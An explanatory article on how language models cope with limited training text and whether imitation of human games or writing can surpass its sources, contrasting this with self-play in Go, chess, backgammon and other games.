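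They repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a gain of more than fivefold each time. Their fitted curves suggest that the gain would persist with more text. But Llama 3's training set was more than 9,000 times larger than their largest, so it is still a guess that the gain would hold at the scale at which developers work.

Using an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every model in it has to run for every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this with distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a better one. They trained one new model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the improvement. Distillation even worked when the teacher was a single model of the same size and design as the student, which ended up with a lower loss than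 its teacher. A model can therefore surpass its teacher, at least when the teacher is another model and the student also trains on the original human text.

Kim and colleagues also tried some of these methods on an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but much of it came from better training settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the 4 billion tokens raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the model trained on all 73 billion tokens did not have these changes.

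### Improvements in 2026

Several groups have since got more out of a fixed stock of text by changing it between training passes, combining more models, or having another model rewrite it. Their gains depend a good deal on how well they tuned the ordinary method they compared against.

Chen and colleagues varied the text so that the model rarely trained on exactly the same example twice. They replaced some tokens with random ones, reversed some passages and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead instead of the next one. Random replacement alone lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.841, and combining all three changes lowered it to 3.805. But when they moved the middle of a passage to the end, the model overfitted as early as before. Their weight decay was only 0.033, far below the values that worked best for Kim and colleagues. Stronger weight decay might have prevented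 some of the same overfitting.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* addresses this problem by training a model to predict the next token in two versions of each passage, the original and one with a random share of the tokens hidden. Adding this method to a baseline that already had strong weight decay helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. The same study re-examined diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens and had seemed to cope much better with repeated text. With ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and a standard model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from poor tuning of the standard model.

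The study also found a fault in the Chinchilla formula. The formula has separate terms for model size and text, so it predicts that a shortage of text harms small and large models equally. In the experiments, it harmed large models more. A developer who keeps enlarging a model without finding new text therefore gains less from the added size than the formula predicts.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to build large ensembles with less computation. They saved 128 copies of a model from two long training runs instead of training every model from scratch. During each run, they repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps, so that the model settled on one solution, moved away from it and settled on another. After the first few rounds, they also trained each copy to match the predictions of the one before it. They then used a little text that none of the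 copies had trained on to decide how much weight each should have in the average.

They report a data efficiency of 12.9 using 100 million tokens. Their reference model differs from Kim and colleagues' baseline, so the figure isn't comparable with 5.17. In their set-up, an ordinary ensemble of eight models already reached about 10. The new method reached about 12 with the same number of epochs, and 12.9 with nearly four times as many.

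Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, had a model rephrase each document or turn it into another form, such as a question and answer. They rewarded this rewriter for staying faithful to the source and for producing text that the model in training could still learn from. This was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much new text as plain repetition, and they conclude that human text is "underutilized rather than exhausted". But their rewriter was an existing model that had already trained on far more text than the experiment allowed. The faithfulness reward should limit how much outside knowledge it adds, but may not exclude it all. Stanford HAI still finds no definitive evidence that text written by AI can fully make up for a shortage of human text in pre-training.

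Text generated by simple rules has done worse. Stern and colleagues trained models on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training them on human language. For the same total computation, repeating 100 million tokens of real text worked better. The artificial sequences helped only when they were added on top of the normal training, and that benefit had vanished by the time the model had a billion tokens of real text. Computers can produce any number of nested brackets, but these have little to do with most of what people write, whereas the games a Go program plays against itself are examples of the task it is learning.

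### More from the same text is not better text

These experiments are good evidence for Zoellner's fourth reason, that regularization makes data limits matter less than people claim. They also give some support to Hobson's view that a more data-efficient algorithm would end the period of limited data. But the gains so far would only postpone the problem. If the demand for text doubles every year, a fivefold gain in data efficiency would offset a little over two years of that growth.

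Gains in data efficiency don't support the fifth reason, that models become superhuman once the data runs out. A data efficiency of five means that a model is about as good as the baseline would be with five times as much text of the same kind. This makes up for having less text, but the text still shows the same skills at the same level. A lower loss also doesn't mean that a model is better than the people who wrote the text. If most people would get a sum wrong, the model gets a lower loss by predicting the wrong answer.

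The researchers also gave their models ordinary tests, and the models scored far below the human level. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mandal and colleagues' best ensemble answered 49% correctly. Much of the gap is due to the tiny training sets, and the same methods applied to trillions of tokens would produce a far better model. But the researchers didn't compare any model with the people whose writing it had learned from, so their results don't show whether a model can surpass those people through imitation alone.

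## How far models get from human records alone

In chess, researchers can train a model to predict the moves in human games, let it play, and check whether its rating is higher than those of the people who played the games. Nobody made this comparison in the experiments with text. Researchers call it transcendence when a model that only learned to imitate does better than every person who produced its data. If a model surpassed the best humans in this way, Zoellner's fifth point would no longer depend on self-play.

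### Imitation as a vote

It may seem that an imitator must copy people's mistakes along with their good moves. *Transcendence* works out when this is true. Suppose that k people produced the data, and let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that person i gives answer y in situation x. In chess, x is a position and y is a move. Each answer earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after the move, and R(f) is the average reward of someone who answers according to f. The model transcends its sources if

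R(model) > max(R(f₁), ..., R(fₖ))

It has to beat the best of the k people, which is harder than beating the average one.

Now suppose that everyone contributes equally to the data on every position. With unlimited data, a model that learns to predict moves will end up with the average of their probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + ... + fₖ(y|x)) / k

If the model picks its moves at random with these probabilities, the effect is the same as picking a player at random before each move and letting that player choose the move. The average reward of a model that imitates the players exactly is therefore the average of the players' rewards, which can't be higher than the best player's.

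A model can do better if it favours its most probable moves. Programmers control this with a setting called the sampling temperature, τ. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most probable move nearly every time. The study proves that a model outperforms the best person it learned from at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always picking the most probable move would outperform that person.

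Suppose ten players each find the best move 60% of the time in any position and otherwise choose evenly among four worse moves, so each worse move has a probability of 10%. A model that imitates them exactly also finds the best move 60% of the time. Sampling from that model at a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 0.36/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. Always picking the most probable move raises it to 100%. This is in effect a vote among the players, which the best move always wins because their errors are spread over several other moves. The method can even work with a single player who usually finds the best move and sometimes moves at random.

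Voting fails when most players make the same mistake. Suppose that in certain positions seven of the ten players always fall for the same trap, while the other three always avoid it. The bad move then has a probability of 70%, so a model that picks the most probable move is always wrong there. If these positions make up a share s of all positions, the model is right in 1 − s of them, and each of the three better players is right in 0.6(1 − s) + s. The model stays ahead of them as long as s is below about 29%. A billion more games by the same ten players would not help, because the bad move would still be the most common one in those positions.

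### Learning from beginners

The researchers tested the theory by training models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models read each game as text, one character at a time. They never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

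At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. For the first model, that is a large lead of about 500 points over the best players it was trained on. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the best players in its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't do so at any temperature.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers examined 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of this increase came from large gains in a few positions, as expected if the vote was removing occasional blunders. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

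The researchers think the third model failed because its data was not diverse enough. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who often blunders, and different players blunder in different places. But the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players comes from weaker understanding as well as carelessness. 1500-rated players may all fail to understand much the same things, and in that case a vote among them can't supply what is missing. In support of this, the researchers found that moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits. The evidence is thin because it comes from three sets of games and leaves out most middlegame positions, which rarely occur twice.

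Tests by Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, count against the idea that such a small model, which has to work out the position from text, can't play much better than 1500. Badanin had many chess models play Stockfish at a fixed, limited strength. The model trained on players up to 1500 was rated 1733 on Stockfish's own scale, which doesn't match Lichess's. Chess-GPT, which is about the same size and also reads games as text but learned from games without that rating limit, was rated 1873. So the design leaves some room for better play, and the training games seem to matter.

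Even the successful models reached only the level of an ordinary online player. The researchers describe the effect as the removal of errors and warn that it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. They also found that lower sampling temperatures improved language models' answers on a reading test, but they didn't compare the models with the people whose writing the models had learned from.

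### Combining what different people know

People also differ in what they know, and a model can benefit from this by learning from all of them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three ways an imitator can beat its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To control what each source knew, they simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places. They trained language models on these paragraphs, then had the models complete statements of fact.

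Denoising is the vote described above. In one experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on data from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. The experts' errors were spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer could be the most probable without having a majority.

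Selection works when people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and made each expert more likely to state facts from familiar ones. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. For two experts, a and b, they show that transcendence by an exact imitator requires

average of [r_a(x) − r_b(x)] × [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] > 0

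Here r_a(x) is the reward that expert a earns on question x, and g(a|x) is the probability that a text on that question comes from a. In other words, people who are better at a subject should tend to write more about it. This removes the earlier assumption that every expert contributes equally on every question, so a model may not need a low temperature to outperform its sources.

For example, suppose that a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. Each writes 90% of the texts in their own field. An exact imitator of these texts would be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time in both fields. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each field, it would beat both experts, who would score 50%, but it would still be worse than the lawyer at law. Selection therefore explains how a chatbot can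 know more subjects than any one person, but not how it could be better than the best specialist in a subject. In chess, breadth and specialist skill are harder to separate, because the same player has to handle the opening, the tactics and the endgame.

Generalization means answering a question that none of the sources could answer. For example, if one expert knows which company a person works for and another knows where that company is based, neither can say where the person's employer is based. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on single facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. On questions that needed facts from two experts, the model was right 34% of the time, against 20% for a simple guess based on which words tend to occur together. It had learned nearly all the single facts but had trouble combining them.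 When it wrote down the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%, because each step then needed only a fact that some expert knew, which made the task one of selection.

They leave out a fourth possibility, skill discovery, in which a model learns a skill that none of its sources had. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for this possibility. Its article *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a hypothetical model that must predict what the astronomer Tycho Brahe will write in his journal. Brahe recorded the position of Mars every evening but never worked out the laws of planetary motion. A model that had worked them out would predict his entries better, so training would favour it. The article adds that current language models don't seem quite able to do this yet, and cites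 research in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

The example works because the motion of Mars determined the numbers and Brahe only recorded them. Chess players, by contrast, choose their moves, so a model that predicts those moves has to predict their mistakes too. But a game record also contains the result, and a model that learns to predict results can learn which positions tend to lead to wins, even if the players misjudged them.

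### What search adds to a human-trained network

Allie, a chess model with 355 million parameters, makes use of those results. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million human blitz games to predict the next move, how long the player would think and who would win. Its predictions of the winner were about as accurate as Stockfish's, partly because it also received the players' ratings. They then let several versions play on Lichess, where 2,412 people played nearly 7,500 games against them. The table shows how well each version performed against players with ratings of about 2500:

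| How Allie chose its moves | Performance rating |
|---|---|
| At random, using the learned probabilities | 2136 |
| The most probable move | 2260 |
| Search with 50 simulations per move | 2318 |
| Search with 50 simulations on average, more where a human would think longer | 2528 |

Choosing the most probable move raised Allie's rating by 124 points, which fits the theory of voting. But this version was instructed to play like a 2500-rated player and fell 240 points short, so it did not surpass the players it was imitating. It lost 75% of its games against people rated above 2400. Without search, Allie made blunders that strong players would avoid.

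Search, which tries continuations and compares the positions they lead to, made up the difference. Zhang and colleagues used very little search because they wanted Allie to match its opponents rather than beat them. Programs built for strength examine tens of thousands to millions of positions before a move. Allie might play much better with that much search, but its strength would then come partly from the rules of chess, which let it explore positions no human has reached.

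### Maia-3 and the strongest players

Maia-3 is the largest of the three models that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves. It predicts them slightly better than Allie does with search, and it has less than a quarter as many parameters. It also plays much better than most earlier imitators. In Badanin's tests it had a rating of 2271, about 600 points above its predecessor, Maia-2.

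Training on more human games may not add much strength. Badanin's own model, CHSM8, was trained in one pass over 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. It reached a rating of about 1700 after the first 5%, or some 53 million games, and the remaining billion added fewer than 140 points. This pattern may partly reflect the training schedule, which changed the size of the training steps during the run. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that a shortage of human games limited Allie more than the model's size did, though they measured how well it predicted moves, not how well it played.

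Training on games by stronger players helped a little. Badanin trained CHSM8 further on 26 million games in which at least one player was rated 2200 or higher, and its rating rose from 1837 to 1890. A version also trained on Magnus Carlsen's online games was rated 1903, a difference within the margin of error. A rating of 1903 corresponds to a score of about 36% against Stockfish at its 2000 setting, which Carlsen would beat easily. Training on Hikaru Nakamura's games made the model better at predicting his moves but slightly worse at playing.

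Records of strong players' games seem to leave out information that would help predict their moves. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found that a smaller version of Maia-3 predicted 60.1% of the blitz moves played by people with Lichess ratings above 3000. Carlson then built a system that also received Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked as most likely, and it predicted 66.1%. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, the evaluations made almost no difference. Maia-3's 16 candidates included the strongest players' move 99.7% of the time, but the network was worse at identifying which candidate would hold up under careful calculation. A game record contains the move a player chose after calculating, but not the lines the player considered and rejected. Carlson found a similar pattern in Go.

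Carlson also found that many highly rated accounts on Lichess are not human, or have had help. Registered programs and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its terms of service produced 76% to 98% of the raw data from accounts rated above 3000, and 12% to 42% between 2800 and 2900. Unless developers remove these accounts, a model that imitates the highest-rated players will partly be imitating programs. Its strength could then overstate how much can be learned from human games.

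### Models trained on a program's judgements

Some networks play chess at grandmaster level without search but are not examples of transcendence. The best known is a 2024 DeepMind model with 270 million parameters. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. Its training positions came from 10 million human games, but it learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of every legal move in each position, not the moves the humans played. Producing those 15.3 billion evaluations would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

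The human games therefore supplied only the positions, and Stockfish, a superhuman program, supplied the answers. Against other programs on Lichess, the model had a rating of 2299, lower than the 2713 Stockfish had with the same thinking time used to produce the training data.

Queen, a language model from Princeton, also learned from programs. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimate its Lichess blitz rating at 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. They built Queen by connecting an ordinary language model to a network from the Leela project that already played at a nearly superhuman level. They then improved Queen's explanations over seven rounds. In each round, Queen explained a position and the positions its three candidate moves would lead to, and another language model merged these explanations into a better one for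 Queen to learn from. They used Stockfish to filter out the explanations with worse moves and to suggest a good move if all three candidates were mistakes.

Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested a version that used a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's network, and its rating before those rounds was only 514. Another model that lost all its test games also received 514, so this is close to the bottom of their scale. They didn't put this version through the seven rounds, which might have improved it.

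Badanin tested both kinds of model under the same conditions:

| Model | What it learned from | Parameters | Rating on Stockfish's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | Human moves | 23 million | 1657 |
| CHSM8 | Human moves | 210 million | 1837 |
| Maia-3 | Human moves | 79 million | 2271 |
| Queen | Leela's network, Stockfish and a language model's explanations | 3.3 billion | 2354 |
| DeepMind's smallest model | Stockfish's evaluations | 9 million | 2403 |
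| DeepMind's largest model | Stockfish's evaluations | 270 million | 2505 |

DeepMind's smallest model is 566 points ahead of CHSM8, although it has less than a twentieth as many parameters and its training positions came from about a hundredth as many games. A human game shows one move per position, which may be a mistake, whereas Stockfish used search to evaluate about 30 moves per position. Monroe and colleagues provide similar evidence. They used the design behind Maia-3 for a model trained on Leela's self-play games. Without search, it was rated 75 points above DeepMind's largest model in their tournament. Maia-3 is 234 points below the same DeepMind model in Badanin's tests, though it is also less than half the size of the model trained on Leela's games.

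If Maia-3 were 234 points below DeepMind's largest model on Lichess, as it is in the table, its blitz rating against humans would be about 2660, a little under the median grandmaster's. Gaps between programs can change a great deal when they play humans, so the true figure could be quite different. But nothing here suggests that a network trained only to imitate people can beat the best human players without search.

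### Unlimited human Go games

The real supply of human games may be too small to show what imitation can do. Forum commenters have debated whether a model trained on vastly more human Go games would be enough for superhuman play. In their thought experiment, the games are all different and at the same level as the real ones. They also date from before 2014, when no superhuman Go program existed for the players to learn from.

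One commenter expected that developers could cheaply tune a model trained on human Go games to play at a superhuman level, because it could draw on the combined knowledge of all the players it had learned from. Another thought the model might become slightly better than the best human but nowhere near as good as AlphaZero, because it would be rewarded for predicting human moves and none of the games would show play at AlphaZero's level.

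The optimistic view relies on selection and generalization, and more games would probably help with both. They would include more rare positions and more examples of specialists playing the kinds of positions they understood best. To predict the strongest professionals' moves, the model might also have to learn some of the calculation behind them. DeepMind's chess models show that a network can learn much of what search finds, at least when the training data explicitly includes those results.

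Training on more human games would not rid a model of errors that nearly all players shared. Before self-play programs became strong, Go professionals generally thought it was a mistake to invade a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game. The programs often did so, and professionals have since adopted the move. Even in an unlimited supply of games from before 2014, most players would avoid it, so a model that chose the most probable move would avoid it too. The results from chess also support the sceptic's view, though CHSM8 and Maia-3 are tiny compared with the largest language models.

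If tuning means only prompting the model to play like the strongest professionals, or training it a little more on their best games, the model is still imitating them. Developers could instead use the results of the games to estimate how often each move led to a win. The model could then prefer an unpopular move that worked well for the few people who tried it, such as the early corner invasion. It would be learning from scores, even though humans played every game, and this might correct some errors that the players shared. This method would work less well for moves that hardly anyone had tried, or for moves that succeed only when a stronger player follows them up. To learn about those, the model would have to play them itself, and the human games would be only a starting point.

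## How self-play replaces human records

DeepMind phased out human games in training its Go programs. The first AlphaGo learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a stronger one beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Master, which won 60–0 against top professionals in online games in January 2017, still started from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented later that year, learned without any. AlphaZero then used much the same method to learn chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess).

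AlphaGo Zero trained without human game records and was the strongest of the AlphaGo programs, so human records did not set the limit on a Go program's strength.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which uses a single neural network with two outputs. The network receives the current position and the seven before it. One output, p, gives a probability for each possible move. The other, v, is a number from −1 to 1 that estimates the result for the player to move, where 1 means a certain win. The network's parameters, θ, start random, so both outputs are useless at first.

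Before every move, the program runs a tree search, which explores continuations from the current position in 1,600 short runs called simulations. At each position along the way, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + k × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through this move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. T is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and k is a constant. The second part favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has hardly tried. It shrinks as N grows, so the search relies less on the network's proposal and more on Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that evaluation in the average for every move that led there.

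The program then turns the number of simulations for each move into a new set of probabilities, π. Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 50% and move B 10%, but the search found better positions after B, so it ran 1,200 simulations on B and 400 on A. In π, B has 75% and A has 25%. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks its move according to these probabilities. After that, it plays the move with the most simulations. It plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. The result, z, is 1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.

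Each position has now become a training example, with π as the target for p and z as the target for v. Training changes θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44.

The second term compares the network's proposal, p, with the search result, π. It multiplies the logarithm of each move's probability in p by the move's share in π, adds up the products and reverses the sign. In the example, this gives −(0.25 × ln 0.5 + 0.75 × ln 0.1), or about 1.90. Its minimum, about 0.56, would occur if p matched π exactly.

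The third term is weight decay, the form of regularization that also helped language models trained on little text. ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, and c is only 0.0001.

After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network and generated the next self-play games.

The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network proposes. Training then teaches the network to propose those moves without the 1,600 simulations previously needed to find them, so the next search starts from a better proposal. The results of finished games are just as important. Without them, the network and the search could converge on evaluations unrelated to winning, much as a language model can deteriorate when it trains on its own text.

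### Where the new information comes from

Nobody told AlphaGo Zero which moves were good, but DeepMind gave it the rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. DeepMind also designed the network for a 19 × 19 grid, and training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change who is winning.

AlphaGo Zero had to learn from its own games, and a game's result contains very little information. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that each game yields only one win or loss. AlphaGo Zero's first run produced 4.9 million games, so the results alone contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. The search adds much more information because it produces a probability for each possible move at every turn. Training in that run processed about 1.4 billion positions, counting repeats.

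The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so in principle nothing AlphaZero learned was new. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard theories of information can't account for what it learned. In Claude Shannon's theory, processing data in a fixed way can't add information to it. In Andrey Kolmogorov's, the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a fairly short program containing the rules and the training method could produce AlphaZero's entire network. Both theories therefore seem to imply that the network learned almost nothing.

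But both theories ignore how much computation is needed. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules and wouldn't need the games. Finzi and colleagues instead measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, which they call epiplexity. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. Patterns emerge that move and interact in regular ways, and a learner that can't simulate every square can still predict a good deal by recognising these patterns.

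Computation can create information for such a learner. Self-play uses the rules of Go to generate examples, from which the network learns regularities that nobody could have found just by reading the rules. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that these regularities will help with any particular task, but in self-play they usually do, because the program practises the same game it will later play against others.

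### Expert games and self-play in backgammon

The most direct way to test whether self-play can replace human records is to train similar programs on each and compare them. Gerald Tesauro of IBM did this for backgammon around 1990.

Tesauro's first program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games. Its network received the number of pieces on each point of the board and hand-made features, which are numbers calculated from the position to represent concepts experts use. In 1989 Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the International Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game-playing programs.

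The second, TD-Gammon, learned by self-play with a simpler method than AlphaGo Zero's. For each roll of the dice, the network estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, and the program played the move with the best estimate. Training then moved the network's previous estimate closer to the new one and, at the end of the game, moved the last estimate closer to the actual result. Over many games, information about winning and losing spread back from the final positions to the opening. TD stands for "temporal difference", the difference between one estimate and the next.

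Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, tested the networks against Gammontool, a commercial program that human experts would beat about 75% of the time:

| Training | Input | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | Board only | 59.4% |
| Self-play | Board only | 66.2% |
| Expert games (Neurogammon) | Board and hand-made features | 65% |
| Self-play | Board and hand-made features | 73% |

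In the fairest comparison, the two networks that received only the board played 10,000 games against each other, and the self-taught one won 55%. It also won 50% of 10,000 games against Neurogammon, even though Neurogammon had the hand-made features. Once Tesauro added those features to the self-play network, it won nearly 60% of games against Neurogammon.

The network trained on expert games had far less data. Tesauro's database held just over 15,000 expert positions, while the best self-play network without features trained on 200,000 games, or at least ten million positions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a self-play position is more useful for training than an expert one. The self-taught network may have done better only because it could keep generating new positions.

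Tesauro suggested another possible reason. Experts often play for complicated blocking positions, and a network that copies them may end up in situations it can't handle. A network that learns from its own games at least practices the positions that its strategy leads to.

Later versions, all with hand-made features, played some of the best humans in the world. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports the results in points, since a single game of backgammon can be worth more than one:

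| Version | Opponents | Games | TD-Gammon's net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, late 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0, 1992 | Top players, including former champions | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1, by 1995 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 |

Robertie, a former world champion, trailed TD-Gammon 2.1 until the last game of the session. He thought the program would be the favourite in a long contest because it never got tired or careless. But the matches were short for a game with dice, and TD-Gammon narrowly lost even the last one. The results show that it had nearly caught up with the best humans, but they don't show that it was superhuman.

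TD-Gammon corrected a mistake that experts shared. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had answered certain opening rolls by "slotting", which means leaving a single piece where the opponent can easily hit it, in the hope of building a strong position there. A model that imitated the most popular expert move would have slotted too. TD-Gammon played out the alternatives thousands of times, and moving one of the rearmost pieces turned out to be better. A few top players won tournaments with this move, and slotting virtually disappeared from competition.

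### Human games and self-play in Go

Silver and colleagues made a similar comparison for AlphaGo Zero. They trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, while the network trained by self-play predicted 49.0%. Although the self-play network was worse at predicting human moves, it was beating the network trained on human games within 24 hours of starting its training.

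This comparison has limits too. The KGS players were amateurs, so a network trained on professional games might have played better. The self-taught network's training data also took much more computation to produce. And Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who would win a professional game, but their table shows a smaller error for the self-taught one.

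After 36 hours of training, the self-taught program overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against that version under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. This is the version that played AlphaGo Master, and it won 89–11. The ratings below come mostly from games between the programs, with five seconds per move:

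| Program | Started from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4858 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3055 |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and also had hand-made features and an older way of evaluating positions. The 89–11 result therefore doesn't prove that human games hold a program back, but it does show that a program can become stronger without them than any program that had used them.

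AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what human players knew, though not in the usual order. It learned standard corner sequences and eventually preferred variations that professionals had not known. But it was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

The last row of the table shows how much AlphaGo Zero depends on search. Without search, the network was more than 2,000 points weaker, though still nearly as strong as the program that beat Fan Hui. Search also helps programs that have learned from human games, as it did with Allie. CrazyAra, which plays the chess variant crazyhouse, learned from human games on Lichess. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) reports that in December 2018, using search, CrazyAra won four of five informal games against Justin Tan, the 2017 world champion. Five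 games are too few to measure its lead, but they suggest that search can make a network trained on human games stronger than the people it learned from, even without self-play.

### Computation as the new limit

When a program makes its own training games, the supply of games depends on how much computation its developers can pay for. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how playing strength depends on computation in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex suits this purpose because its rules are simple and its board can be any size. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

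On each board, strength stayed near the level of random play until training had used a certain amount of computation. It then rose steadily until it reached perfect play. During the rise, the best models closely followed

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4400

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, n is the width of the board, and a rating of zero means perfect play. Ten times the computation therefore raises the rating by about 500 points. Doubling it adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three against a model trained with half the computation. Each extra row and column raises the computation needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

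Unlike Chinchilla's formula, which had a term for the amount of text, this one has no term for data. More computation produces more games, so the number of games never sets a separate limit. Performance stops rising only because perfect play can't be improved. On the 9 × 9 board, a single graphics card reached that level in under three hours. If the sevenfold increase continued, an 11 × 11 board would take the same card about six days.

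Developers can also choose whether to use computation during training or during play. In Jones's experiments, each tenfold increase in training let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search during play, until no search remained.

Better methods can reduce the computation that self-play needs. Wu, who developed KataGo, compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go. Training ELF took about 74 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor would do in 74 years. KataGo became stronger than ELF's final version with about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth as much. It did this in 19 days with fewer than 30 processors, from only 4.2 million games.

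Several of KataGo's improvements let it learn more from each game. For example, its network learned to predict who would own each point on the board at the end, as well as who would win. If a player lost because of a misjudgement in one corner, the ownership of the points shows where the mistake was, which the result alone doesn't.

KataGo also searched thoroughly on only a quarter of its moves and trained only on those. It played the rest quickly, so it finished more games with the same computation. In a sense, data can be scarce even in self-play, because each game gives only one noisy sign of who was ahead. But developers can reduce that scarcity with more computing power or better methods, without more human games.

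Wu got part of the saving from techniques designed specifically for Go, so KataGo used more human knowledge of the game than AlphaZero did. It still started from random play and learned from no human games.

### Hidden pieces in Stratego

Chess and Go players can see the whole board. Stratego is harder for a program because each player arranges 40 pieces in secret before trying to capture the other's flag. A player learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of their own. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

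DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play, without human data. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it came third among the ranked players on Gravon, an online games site, after 50 ranked matches. It played at an expert level but was not better than the best humans.

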